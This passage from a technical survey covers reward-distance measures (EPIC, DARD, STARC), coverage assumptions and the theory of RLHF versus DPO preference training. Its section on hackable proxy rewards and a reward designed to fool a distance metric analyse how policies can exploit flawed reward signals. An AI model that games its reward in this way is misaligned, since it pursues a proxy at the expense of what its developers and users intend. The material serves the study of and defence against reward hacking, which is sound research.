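On expert data, Mirage's measured distance from the true reward is the same as the true reward's distance from itself, although a policy trained on Mirage does terribly. On random data, Mirage still measures as closer to the true reward than either of the good learned rewards. Its 95% interval there runs from 0.003 to 0.035, because the result depends on whether a few trajectories happen to pass the spot where Mirage is wrong. Mixing expert and random actions exposes the error, because the expert actions get the agent around the wall and the random ones make it wander.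 The maze's designers knew where the error was, but in general a developer cannot know whether a mixture has reached every place where a reward is wrong.

EPIC did well on the rewards that the researchers had not designed to fool it. It ranked them in the same order with all three kinds of data, and low distances also corresponded to high returns in a second maze where the wall was in a different position. These results support using EPIC to rank rewards, even though the distances are far too large for the theorem to guarantee anything useful.

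### DARD and impossible transitions

To remove shaping, EPIC averages over drives between any two junctions, including junctions with no road between them. A learned reward has never had data on such drives, so its values for them are arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws next states from a model of the environment:

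$$C_{\mathrm{DARD}}(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S'')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S',A,S'')\bigr].$$

S′ is now a state that action A can reach from s, and S″ is one that A can reach from s′. The last term can still pair states with no direct connection, but they are at least near each other. DARD then measures correlation as EPIC does.

Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances in two simulations. In one, an agent steers around bouncing balls, and in the other, called Reacher, it controls a robot arm. They used data from random actions and from an expert.

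| Task and learned reward | DARD, random data | DARD, expert data | EPIC, random data | EPIC, expert data | Return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balls, from reward labels | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.690 | 0.613 | 12.0 |
| Balls, from preferences | 0.110 | 0.060 | 0.697 | 0.650 | 10.8 |
| Reacher, from reward labels | 0.050 | 0.184 | 0.182 | 0.175 | 82.3 |
| Reacher, from preferences | 0.064 | 0.251 | 0.165 | 0.170 | 32.8 |

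In the balls task, EPIC puts a good reward almost as far from the true one as an unrelated reward would be. In Reacher, it puts the reward learned from preferences closer to the true reward than the other learned reward, although the preference-based one produced a much worse policy. DARD ranks the two learned rewards correctly in both tasks and with both kinds of data, but the distances depend heavily on the data. On expert data, the good Reacher reward has a distance of 0.184, nearly three times the bad one's distance on random data. A fixed threshold, such as accepting any reward with a distance below 0.1, would therefore not work.

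Whether to ignore impossible transitions depends on how the reward will be used. Wulfe and colleagues also tested a reward that was correct on possible transitions and random on impossible ones. EPIC gave it a distance of about 0.6 in the balls task and DARD gave it 0. DARD's distance is the better measure if the environment will stay the same, but if an impossible transition becomes possible, as when a new bridge opens, its reward will matter. DARD also works badly when all the transitions available from a state have nearly the same reward, as in robotics with very short time steps, because small errors in the learned reward then dominate the comparison.

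DARD came without a regret bound. Skalse and colleagues add that some impossible transitions still affect it. In their example, three states follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. Two rewards are 0 on every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones. All policies are equally good under either reward, yet the DARD distance between the two rewards is above 0.

### How STARC works

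STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that Skalse and colleagues designed to bound regret from both sides. The user computes one as follows:

1. Canonicalise each reward with a linear function c. This removes potential shaping, and also any difference in how an action's average reward divides among its possible next states.
2. Normalise by dividing the canonical reward by its size n, which makes the scale irrelevant.
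3. Measure the distance between the results with a norm, or with a metric that stays within constant factors of one.

One way to do the first step is to pick any fixed policy π and compute

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb E_{S'}\bigl[R(s,a,S')+\gamma V^{\pi}(S')\bigr]-V^{\pi}(s),$$

where V^π is the policy's expected return from each state. The result is how much better it is to take action a once than to follow π straight away. In the earlier shaping example, the route through Y had a return of −28 and the direct route −15. If π tosses a coin between them, its value is −21.5, so the canonical rewards are −6.5 for the road to Y and 6.5 for the direct road. The shaping in that example left both returns as they were, so the canonical rewards don't change.

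Let J₁ be the return under the true reward, J₂ the return under the learned one, and d their STARC distance. If the learned reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\;\le\;U\,\bigl(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\bigr)\,d.$$

The worst-case loss also has a lower bound, since some pair of policies that meets this condition has a loss of at least L times the same range times d. U and L are positive constants that do not depend on the two rewards. The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if the distance is small, and the distance is 0 exactly when the rewards rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues also prove that any other distance with both bounds can differ from a STARC distance only by constant factors.

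### Where STARC assumes coverage

The STARC theorems don't involve K or a data distribution, but they assume that every state is reachable and that sizes and distances are measured with true norms. A norm is 0 only for a reward that is 0 everywhere. Suppose a developer weights the squared rewards by how often each transition occurs in a dataset. A missing transition then has a weight of 0, so a reward that is nonzero only on that transition has a size of 0, and the measure is not a norm on the space of all rewards. But the definition requires a norm only on canonical rewards, so a missing transition does no harm if the other canonical values determine its canonical value. For a version that uses correlation, Skalse and colleagues explicitly require every transition to have positive probability.

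Tiny positive weights satisfy the definition but make U very large. Suppose an app repeatedly chooses between routes A, B and C from a single junction. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, but the learned rewards are 1, 2 and 0. Let π always choose C, so that canonicalising only subtracts C's reward, which is 0 in both cases. Distance is measured with a weighted L₂ norm, with half of the weight on A and a tiny weight on B, so the distance d between the two rewards is small. The policy that is optimal for the learned reward always picks B. Its true reward falls short of the best policy's by the full gap between the best and worst policies, so U must be at least 1/d.

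| Weight on B | STARC distance | Smallest possible U |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 3.6 |
| 0.0001 | 0.028 | 35 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0028 | 354 |
| 0 | 0 | None |

The proof doesn't show how U depends on the weights, because it uses only the fact that any two norms on a finite-dimensional space bound each other up to some constant, and it doesn't calculate that constant. For a weighted L₂ norm, the constant includes a factor of one over the square root of the smallest weight, so cutting that weight by a factor of 100 makes U about ten times as large.

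States that are barely reachable have a similar effect. Suppose the true reward depends only on a choice at one junction, and no policy gets there on more than one trip in a million. If the learned reward also includes a spurious bonus of a few millionths for some choice that comes up on every trip, a policy that takes the bonus and chooses wrongly at the junction can score higher on the learned reward than one that skips the bonus and chooses correctly. The higher-scoring policy earns none of the available true reward, although the distance between the two rewards is only a few millionths. If there are states that no policy can reach, the theorem applies only after the user removes them. Removing them is harmless in the current environment but not if a later change makes them reachable.

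### Two definitions of regret

Skalse and colleagues criticise EPIC because it satisfies neither of their bounds on regret. The EPIC paper does prove a regret bound, which Skalse and colleagues extend to arbitrary pairs of policies. Both claims are correct because the two papers define regret differently.

| | EPIC | STARC |
|---|---|---|
| Policies compared in the original bound | The best policy for each reward | Any two, if the learned reward rates the second at least as highly |
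| What the bound scales with | The size of the true reward, ‖R‖₂ | The gap between the best and worst returns |
| Lower bound on worst-case regret | No | Yes |
| Depends on the environment's transitions | Only through K | Yes, in the distance itself |

A reward can be large even though little depends on the choice of policy. With heavy shaping, ‖R‖₂ might be 1,000 while the best and worst routes differ by one minute. A loss of 0.9 minutes is then 90% of that difference, but EPIC's bound compares it with 1,000. Skalse and colleagues consider the share more informative, because an absolute loss depends on the scale of the reward. But when an app measures reward in minutes, the absolute loss matters too. A driver would hardly mind losing 0.9 minutes, even if that is 90% of the range, but would mind losing five hours even if that is 1%, so a safety case would need both the absolute loss and its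 share of the range.

EPIC also has no lower bound under either definition, since two rewards can rank policies identically in every environment and still have a positive EPIC distance. But a single EPIC distance can support bounds for several environments, as long as K is finite in each. A STARC distance applies to one set of transition probabilities, and the user has to recompute it when those probabilities change.

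Skalse and colleagues compared 223 distance measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with actual regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance with the same norms. Switching the STARC distance to the L₁ norm, which adds up absolute values, raised its correlation to 0.873. The choice of norm mattered even more with EPIC's canonicalisation, and one combination lowered the correlation to 0.052. EPIC and DARD used uniform distributions over states and actions, so the experiment did not test what happens when data are missing.

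In a continuous version of the Reacher task, the STARC distance had to be estimated from samples. The estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90, although the correct value is 0. The estimate for the true reward and its exact opposite was 1.71. The estimates ranked the test rewards as expected, but their errors were too large for them to be used in the regret bound.

### Distances from incomplete samples

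In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) study what happens when reward values are known for only some transitions. On a 10-by-10 grid, EPIC averages over at least 10,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. The usual estimate of EPIC divides each sum of known rewards by the full number of transitions, including those with no data, so the shaping no longer cancels.

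An example with eight states demonstrates this. The true reward is 1 everywhere, with random shaping added, so the canonical reward should always be 0. Over 1,000 simulations, the standard deviation of the canonical reward was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing, and 7.36 with 77% missing.

Their alternative, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), averages over the next states that occur in the sample, then adds average rewards from one step further on to cancel the remaining shaping. Under assumptions that include nearly complete data on ordinary forward moves, they prove an upper bound on the leftover shaping that is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's.

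One test on a 20-by-20 grid compared samples from a reward with samples from a shaped version of it. SRRD approached the correct distance of 0 at lower coverage than EPIC or DARD. When the agent could move only to adjacent squares, coverage stayed below 10% and EPIC did little better than a plain correlation that ignores shaping. A second test used the distances to identify which agent had produced a given reward. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations of task and reward type, and significantly more accurate than DARD in 24.

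This solves only one of the two problems that missing data cause. The grid experiment always compared equivalent rewards, so it tested only whether a method raises false alarms about harmless differences. A safety check also has to find harmful differences. Nyanhongo and colleagues prove that regret goes to 0 as the SRRD distance does, but in practice users compute that distance from sampled transitions. If neither sample includes the lane to the back gate, the reward there cannot affect the computed distance, however well the method removes shaping.

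### Only equivalent rewards are completely safe

A developer might hope to avoid measuring distances altogether by finding a learned reward that never ranks a worse policy above a better one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi'),$$

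and unhackable otherwise. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which can choose actions at random, they prove that two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return.

The proof is geometric. A policy's return depends linearly on its occupancy, and small changes to a stochastic policy can shift that occupancy in every direction the environment allows. Unless the returns under the two rewards increase in the same direction, some small change raises one return and lowers the other.

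Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. The proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot has to decide in advance exactly which rooms to clean, this proxy is unhackable. One plan scores higher than another under the proxy only if it cleans at least one more of those two rooms, which makes up for the loss of at most 1 from skipping the kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. If the robot can act at random, the first proxy is hackable too. It ranks cleaning only the attic on 90% of days, which scores 0.9 under both rewards, above cleaning only the kitchen every day, which is worth 1 to the owner but scores 0 under the proxy.

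Skalse and colleagues state a theorem that, for any finite set of policies, there is a non-trivial unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. They do lie on one line if, for example, an app's only decision is how often to take the motorway instead of a lane. Every non-trivial reward then favours either more motorway or less, so any two such rewards rank the policies in either the same order or the reverse order. Even with the added condition, the theorem only guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, and the reward a developer has learned may not be one.

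*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves a version for models of the environment. If two models are non-trivial and rank policies differently, any large enough set of policies contains two that the models rank in opposite orders. This affects anyone who calculates DARD or STARC with a learned model, because the reward comparison relies on transition probabilities that may be wrong.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is conservative. A single pair of policies in the wrong order makes two rewards hackable, even if the difference is negligible or training would never find those policies. STARC's upper bound limits how large the loss can be when the rewards are close.

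A non-equivalent proxy remains hackable even when the search is limited to policies near a trusted one. The impossibility result holds for any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy that gives every action a positive probability, together with all sufficiently small changes to it. A rule that keeps the trained policy within a fixed distance of such a reference policy still allows all those small changes, so the result applies. The rule can still limit how much return the policy loses (see "Keeping the trained policy close to its data").

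## Preference training of language models

Developers train language models on human preferences in two main ways. Both start with a reference policy π_ref, usually a model already trained to imitate good responses, and with comparisons in which somebody preferred one response y⁺ to another y⁻ for the same prompt x. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to the comparisons, then uses it to score fresh responses and improve the policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model or fresh responses. The two methods provably have the same solution, but only if the comparisons determine the reward of every response the policy could give.

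### How RLHF uses the comparisons

RLHF first chooses the reward model r̂ that makes the recorded preferences most likely under the Bradley–Terry model, in which they depend only on differences in reward. It then looks for the policy that maximises

$$J_{\hat r}(\pi)=\mathbb E_x\Bigl[\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Bigr],$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

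The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. With β = 0.1, doubling a response's probability relative to the reference policy reduces the objective by 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07 units of reward, each time the policy gives that response. The expected reward and the KL divergence are both averages over the policy's own responses, so the training algorithm has to keep sampling new ones as the policy changes.

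Theorists usually evaluate the trained policy by the same objective with the true reward r\* in place of r̂, so regret includes the penalty as well as any lost reward.

### How DPO removes the reward model

For one prompt and any reward r, define a policy that reweights the reference policy towards high rewards:

$$\pi_r(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

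Substituting r(y) = β log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z into the RLHF objective gives

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r).$$

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is 0 only between identical distributions. The best policy is therefore π_r. This also works in reverse, because any policy π implies a reward β log(π/π_ref), up to a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts the rewards of two responses. DPO therefore puts the implied reward into the Bradley–Terry likelihood and adjusts the policy to minimise

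$$-\sum\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

where the sum runs over the comparisons.

Suppose 73% of people prefer one response to another, and the reference policy gives both equally often. The difference in reward is then 1, so with β = 0.1 the log of the probability ratio should be 10, and DPO makes the first response about 22,000 times as likely as the second.

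### Where the equivalence needs coverage

If a policy has the right probability ratio for every pair of responses, it must be the RLHF solution. The comparisons only fix the ratios between responses that people compared. (When they leave responses in separate groups, the ratios between the groups are free too, as the comparison graph in "When behaviour or preferences determine a reward" showed.)

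For example, suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B half the time each and never gives C. All comparisons are between A and B, whose rewards differ by 0.1, and β is 0.1. The right ratio of A to B is then e, or 2.72, and all three of these policies have it:

| Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | DPO loss | Divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
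| 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 | Lowest possible | 0.11 |
| 0.658 | 0.242 | 0.10 | Lowest possible | Infinite |
| 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.99 | Lowest possible | Infinite |

RLHF picks the first policy even if its reward model gives C a score of a million, because giving C any probability makes the penalty infinite. DPO's loss also includes the reference policy, but only at responses in the data, so it does not penalise C.

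In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) argue that the belief that the two methods are equivalent rests on an assumption that DPO's implied reward is correct for every prompt and response. Supervised learning can at best make the reward correct on average over the data distribution. They prove that this isn't enough, even if the reward also has the right constant, which comparisons leave open. In their construction, the implied rewards of A and B are both too low by a small amount √ε, where ε is the mean squared error. The policy's probabilities for A and B are then exp(−√ε/β) times what they should be, and the missing probability goes to C. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.0001, C receives 9.5% of the probability and the objective is minus infinity.

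Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, object that it is unclear whether DPO would ever output the policy in this construction. Every row of the table minimises the loss exactly, which partly answers the objection, but which row training reaches depends on the starting point, the optimiser and the network. Song and colleagues ran a simulation with 500 unrelated responses, half of which were missing from the comparisons. DPO raised the average probability of the missing responses, although the comparisons contained no evidence about their quality.

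The equivalence does hold when policies are restricted to the form π_r, where r belongs to the class of reward models that RLHF would use. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*. No such policy can produce C, because π_r(C) is a multiple of π_ref(C), which is 0. Developers who run DPO on a neural network normally don't impose this restriction.

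### Responses with tiny probabilities

A language model gives every response some probability, so π_ref(C) is never exactly 0. The coverage coefficient is therefore finite, and the infinite divergence in the example cannot occur. However, sampling settings that discard unlikely tokens give some responses zero probability.

But a finite coefficient can still be useless. Suppose C is 100 tokens long and the reference policy gives each token a probability of 0.5, given the tokens before it. C then has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and a policy that always outputs C has a density ratio of 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰. Sampling a billion responses per second from the reference policy would take about 40 trillion years, on average, to produce C once. No real dataset would include it, so DPO's loss would still not distinguish the three policies in the table. The third policy's divergence would be 69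 instead of infinity, and its penalty would be 6.9, far larger than the 0.1 that separates A from B.

Any specific response as long as C has a tiny probability, even a very good one, so C is not unusually strange. Ratios are smaller for policies that spread their probability over many responses, but they still multiply from token to token, as in importance sampling.

A model does not have to learn about each response separately, which is the best reason to think preference training can work despite such ratios. Suppose the reward is linear in known features, and the features of response 2 lie halfway between those of responses 1 and 3. If comparisons show that response 2 is better than response 1 by 1 unit, then response 3 must be better than response 2 by 1 unit, even if nobody has rated response 3. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.5, DPO raises the probability of response 3 from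 33% to 87%, and lowers those of responses 1 and 2 from 33% each to 2% and 12%, respectively.

Song and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why preference training can improve a model while lowering the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses. In a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, both RLHF and DPO learned from comparisons among 50 responses and raised the probability of the best response, which was not among those 50. But if the reward isn't linear and response 3 is terrible, the same comparisons still raise the probability of response 3 to 87%.

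### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues use two coverage conditions to separate the methods. Global coverage is all-policy coverage applied to whole responses. It requires

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\;\le\;C_{\mathrm{glo}}\quad\text{for every policy }\pi\text{, prompt }x\text{ and response }y.$$

Local coverage limits how much more likely a policy can make a response than the reference policy does. The ratio of the two probabilities must be at most C_loc, but only for policies whose average KL divergence from the reference policy is at most some number κ. The denominator is the reference policy's probability because the compared responses are assumed to come from that policy. If another model wrote them, its probability belongs in the denominator instead.

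For DPO, regret is provably at most of order C_glo√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the implied reward on the reference policy's responses. The construction with A, B and C shows that this guarantee fails if C_glo is infinite. A similar failure has been proved for identity preference optimisation, a related offline method with a different loss, and is conjectured for other methods of this kind.

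RLHF needs only local coverage, provided that the learned reward always lies between −R′ and R′. The reference policy has no penalty, so it scores at least −R′. The RLHF policy must score at least as much, while its reward is at most R′. Therefore

$$R'-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\ge -R',\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

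With κ = 2R′/β, regret is at most of order C_loc√ε. C_loc is never larger than C_glo, because it covers fewer policies.

Without the limit on rewards, the reward model could give C an arbitrarily high score, and RLHF would fail in much the same way as DPO. Song and colleagues consider the limit a reasonable assumption because developers routinely clip or normalise the reward model's scores. DPO's implied reward, β log(π/π_ref), has no natural limit.

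This is a real difference between the methods, but local coverage isn't much easier to satisfy for long responses. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, κ is 20. A policy that gives the 100-token response C 10% of the time has a divergence of only about 7, so local coverage has to include it. Its density ratio is about 10²⁹, a tenth of the global coefficient. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a policy with a small KL divergence can have an exponentially large density ratio, and they simply assume that C_loc is reasonably small. (Other penalties, such as the chi-squared divergence, control the ratio more directly; see "Keeping the trained policy close to its data".)

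The formula for π_r gives a better limit. If rewards lie between −R′ and R′, the factor e^{r/β}/Z cannot exceed e^{2R′/β}, whatever the length of the response. For R′ = 1, this limit is about 7.4 with β = 1, 490 million with β = 0.1, and 10⁸⁷ with β = 0.01. The limit applies only if training finds the exact optimum over all policies. Even then, with β = 0.1 and a multiplier of 1, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 would require a mean squared error below about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. The separation is therefore a plausible explanation of why RLHF often did better than DPO in experiments, but it cannot be used to certify a particular model trained with either method.

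### Covering only the best response

A sharper analysis of the reward model's errors appeared in September 2026. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, consider data that contain a numerical rating for each response, and regret without a KL penalty. Let γ be an upper limit on the reward model's root mean square error on the reference policy's responses, after subtracting each prompt's average error. They compare a greedy policy, which picks the response with the highest estimated reward, with a pessimistic one:

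$$\mathrm{regret}_{\mathrm{greedy}}\le 2\gamma\sqrt{C_{\mathcal F}-1},\qquad \mathrm{regret}_{\mathrm{pessimistic}}\le 2\gamma\sqrt{C^*-1}.$$

C\* is the average of 1/p over prompts, where p is the reference policy's probability of the best response. C_F is the same average, except that p is the probability of the least likely response that some candidate reward function ranks first. A finite C_F is a weaker requirement than global coverage, because the reference policy can give zero probability to a response that no candidate ranks first.

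Suppose, as before, that action A makes up 99.9% of the data and action B makes up 0.1%, and that A is best but some candidate reward function prefers B. If γ is 0.01, the greedy bound is 2 × 0.01 × √999, or 0.63, and the pessimistic bound is 0.0006.

The pessimistic method requires the reference policy's probabilities and a valid γ. The probabilities are often easy to get, because a language model can compute the probability of any response. A valid γ is harder to find if the class of reward functions is wrong by an unknown amount. C\* also describes a policy that always gives one particular response to each prompt, so if the best response is a specific string with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ under the reference policy, C\* is 2¹⁰⁰ and pessimism gives no useful bound either. Lee and colleagues leave open whether their comparison of losses for fitting rewards carries over to Bradley–Terry preferences.

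Song and colleagues conjecture that ordinary RLHF has no useful guarantee when the data cover only the best policy, because the KL penalty is too weak a form of pessimism. Earlier work obtained a guarantee in this setting with explicit pessimism, but Song and colleagues describe that method as computationally intractable.

Chen, Li and colleagues propose a version of pessimism that is easier to add to DPO. Their loss corrects for mislabelled comparisons and for a bias towards long responses, and it adds a term proportional to the average of −log π(y|x) over responses from a baseline policy. If the baseline is the data distribution, this term penalises the policy for moving probability away from responses in the data. In the example with A, B and C, it would rule out the second and third policies.

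### Adding fresh samples to DPO

Song and colleagues proposed a hybrid method, HyPO, that keeps DPO's loss and adds a KL penalty estimated from the model's own fresh responses. Nobody has to label these responses, and the method needs no reward model. In 2024 they tested it by training two small Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4 comparing the results with reference summaries:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference policy |
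|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

They also trained the last four layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for general chat. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests responses to instructions, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, which tests conversations, DPO lowered the average score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

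These results fit the idea that DPO drifts because nothing penalises it outside the data. However, HyPO had a lower win rate on summaries than full RLHF. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that coverage may not explain the whole advantage of online methods, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better.

### When the policy cannot express the reward

The regret bound under global coverage assumes that DPO's implied reward is accurate on average, which may be impossible for a model with limited parameters. Gopalan and colleagues give an example of what can then go wrong, even with unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation. Three responses have true rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and the reference policy is uniform, so no density ratio exceeds 3. The trained policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^{−θ}, e^θ and 1. It can therefore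 make the middle response more likely than the worst one only by making the best response less likely than the worst one.

For β = 1, the outcome depends on which pairs people compared:

| Training | θ | Best response | Middle response | Worst response | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between middle and worst | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
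| DPO, equal numbers of all three pairs | −0.43 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between best and middle | −0.5 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| RLHF with the correct reward | −1.0 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 2.42 |

In the second row, DPO fits the common comparisons perfectly but ends up worse than the reference policy. RLHF with the correct reward cannot end up worse, because it can always keep the reference policy without penalty.

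Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not sufficient. This is consistent with Song and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem's assumption about accuracy fails here. The pairs in the harmful comparisons also occur at different rates than they would under the reference policy, which would produce all three pairs equally often and lead to the result in the third row. The example therefore combines a limited policy with a badly unbalanced choice of pairs. A developer should check how often each kind of pair occurs, as well as whether each response occurs.

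AuxDPO, the proposed remedy, adds an adjustable number to the implied reward of each response in the training data, and restricts these numbers to values that would not change the RLHF solution. The supporting theory applies when β is large and the policy stays near the reference policy. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model scored 25.4% accuracy on the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro before training, 27.1% after training on general preferences with DPO, and 39.3% after the same training with AuxDPO.

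*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removes the unbalanced pairs by assuming unlimited comparisons of responses from the reference policy, so any remaining failure comes from the models. The results depend on whether the class of reward models contains the true reward and whether the class of policies contains the best policy.

| Reward class contains the true reward | Policy class contains the best policy | Result |
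|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both find the best policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO can do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO finds the best policy; RLHF can do worse |
| No | No | If the two classes express the same rewards, RLHF and DPO do equally well; otherwise either can win |

The third row shows that RLHF is not always safer than DPO. If a small reward model cannot represent what people want, optimising a policy against it passes the error on to the policy. DPO avoids this step because it does not use a separate reward model. In small experiments with GPT-2 models, RLHF did better when the researchers restricted the policy, and DPO did better when they restricted the reward model.

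Shi and colleagues also find a case where a reward model should need fewer comparisons than DPO. The true reward of a two-token response depends on only a few features of the first token. A reward model can take advantage of this, but a policy's choice of first token also depends on what the second is likely to be, so the policy's implied reward involves many features. If k of d features matter and there are n comparisons, the reward model's squared error is at most of order √(k log d/n), while DPO's is at least of order d/n.

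For k = 5, d = 1,000 and multipliers of 1, these are 0.06 and 0.1 with 10,000 comparisons. With a million comparisons they are 0.006 and 0.001, so the result shows an advantage for the reward model only on small datasets. The result also covers only errors on the pairs in the data, so it does not show that either method is accurate on responses missing from the data.

### Sampling from the current policy

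Unlike the methods so far, on-policy DPO obtains human judgements of the responses that the trained policy comes to prefer. In each round, the current policy writes pairs of responses, people label them, and DPO fits the policy to the new labels. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that this improves coverage as training goes on, without any deliberate exploration.

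Suppose a model initially produces the best response with probability 0.1%. A batch of 5,000 pairs contains 10,000 responses, about ten of which are the best one. If these ten examples raise its probability to 20%, the next batch contains it about 2,000 times. An average over 2,000 examples has a standard error about 14 times smaller than an average over ten, so the second update can be far more precise than the first.

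Kim and colleagues measure coverage by how well the data vary in the feature directions that matter under the best policy. Let C be the worst value of this coefficient among policies within a distance R of the best one, and let ε be the permitted error in the policy's parameters. Leaving out logarithms, fixed multipliers and factors for the number of features, they compare

$$n_{\mathrm{offline}}\;\gtrsim\;\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\qquad\text{with}\qquad n_{\text{on-policy}}\;\approx\;\max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right\}.$$

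With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.01, any method that learns only from the initial policy's responses (an offline method) needs at least on the order of 10 million comparisons in the worst case, whatever its loss function. On-policy DPO needs about 250,000.

Coverage still matters in the first round. Each batch needs at least on the order of C comparisons, or the first update may not move the policy closer to the best one. If the initial policy gives the only good response with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and no other response shares its features, learning never starts. Kim and colleagues suggest mixing in responses from a fixed distribution spread evenly over the feature space. This removes C from the bound and needs only two rounds, but it requires known features and a separate calculation for every possible prompt.

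The theorem also assumes that the policy is linear in those features before normalisation, that the policy class includes the best policy, and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The second assumption rules out the case where Shi and colleagues found that online sampling may not help. In one of their examples, with a correct reward class and a limited policy class, online DPO did no better than offline DPO, even with a sampling method designed to bring it close to RLHF. But when both classes were wrong but equivalent, online DPO could beat both RLHF and offline DPO.

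The reference policy in the loss must also stay the same from round to round. Kim and colleagues point out that if an algorithm measures divergence from the previous round's policy instead, the rewards accumulate. After K rounds with an exact reward, the policy is proportional to π_ref e^{Kr/β}, as if β had been K times smaller. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 then move the policy as far from π_ref as one round at β = 0.01, and eventually the policy gives only the response with the highest reward.

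The assumption of exact labels may be the hardest to meet. To save time and money, developers often use another AI model to label the new responses, and Kim and colleagues note that the policy then converges to that model's preferences. If the labelling model was trained on the original comparisons, it may mislabel the responses that were missing from them. New samples would then cover more of the labelling model's preferences without adding evidence about what people prefer.

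## Keeping the trained policy close to its data

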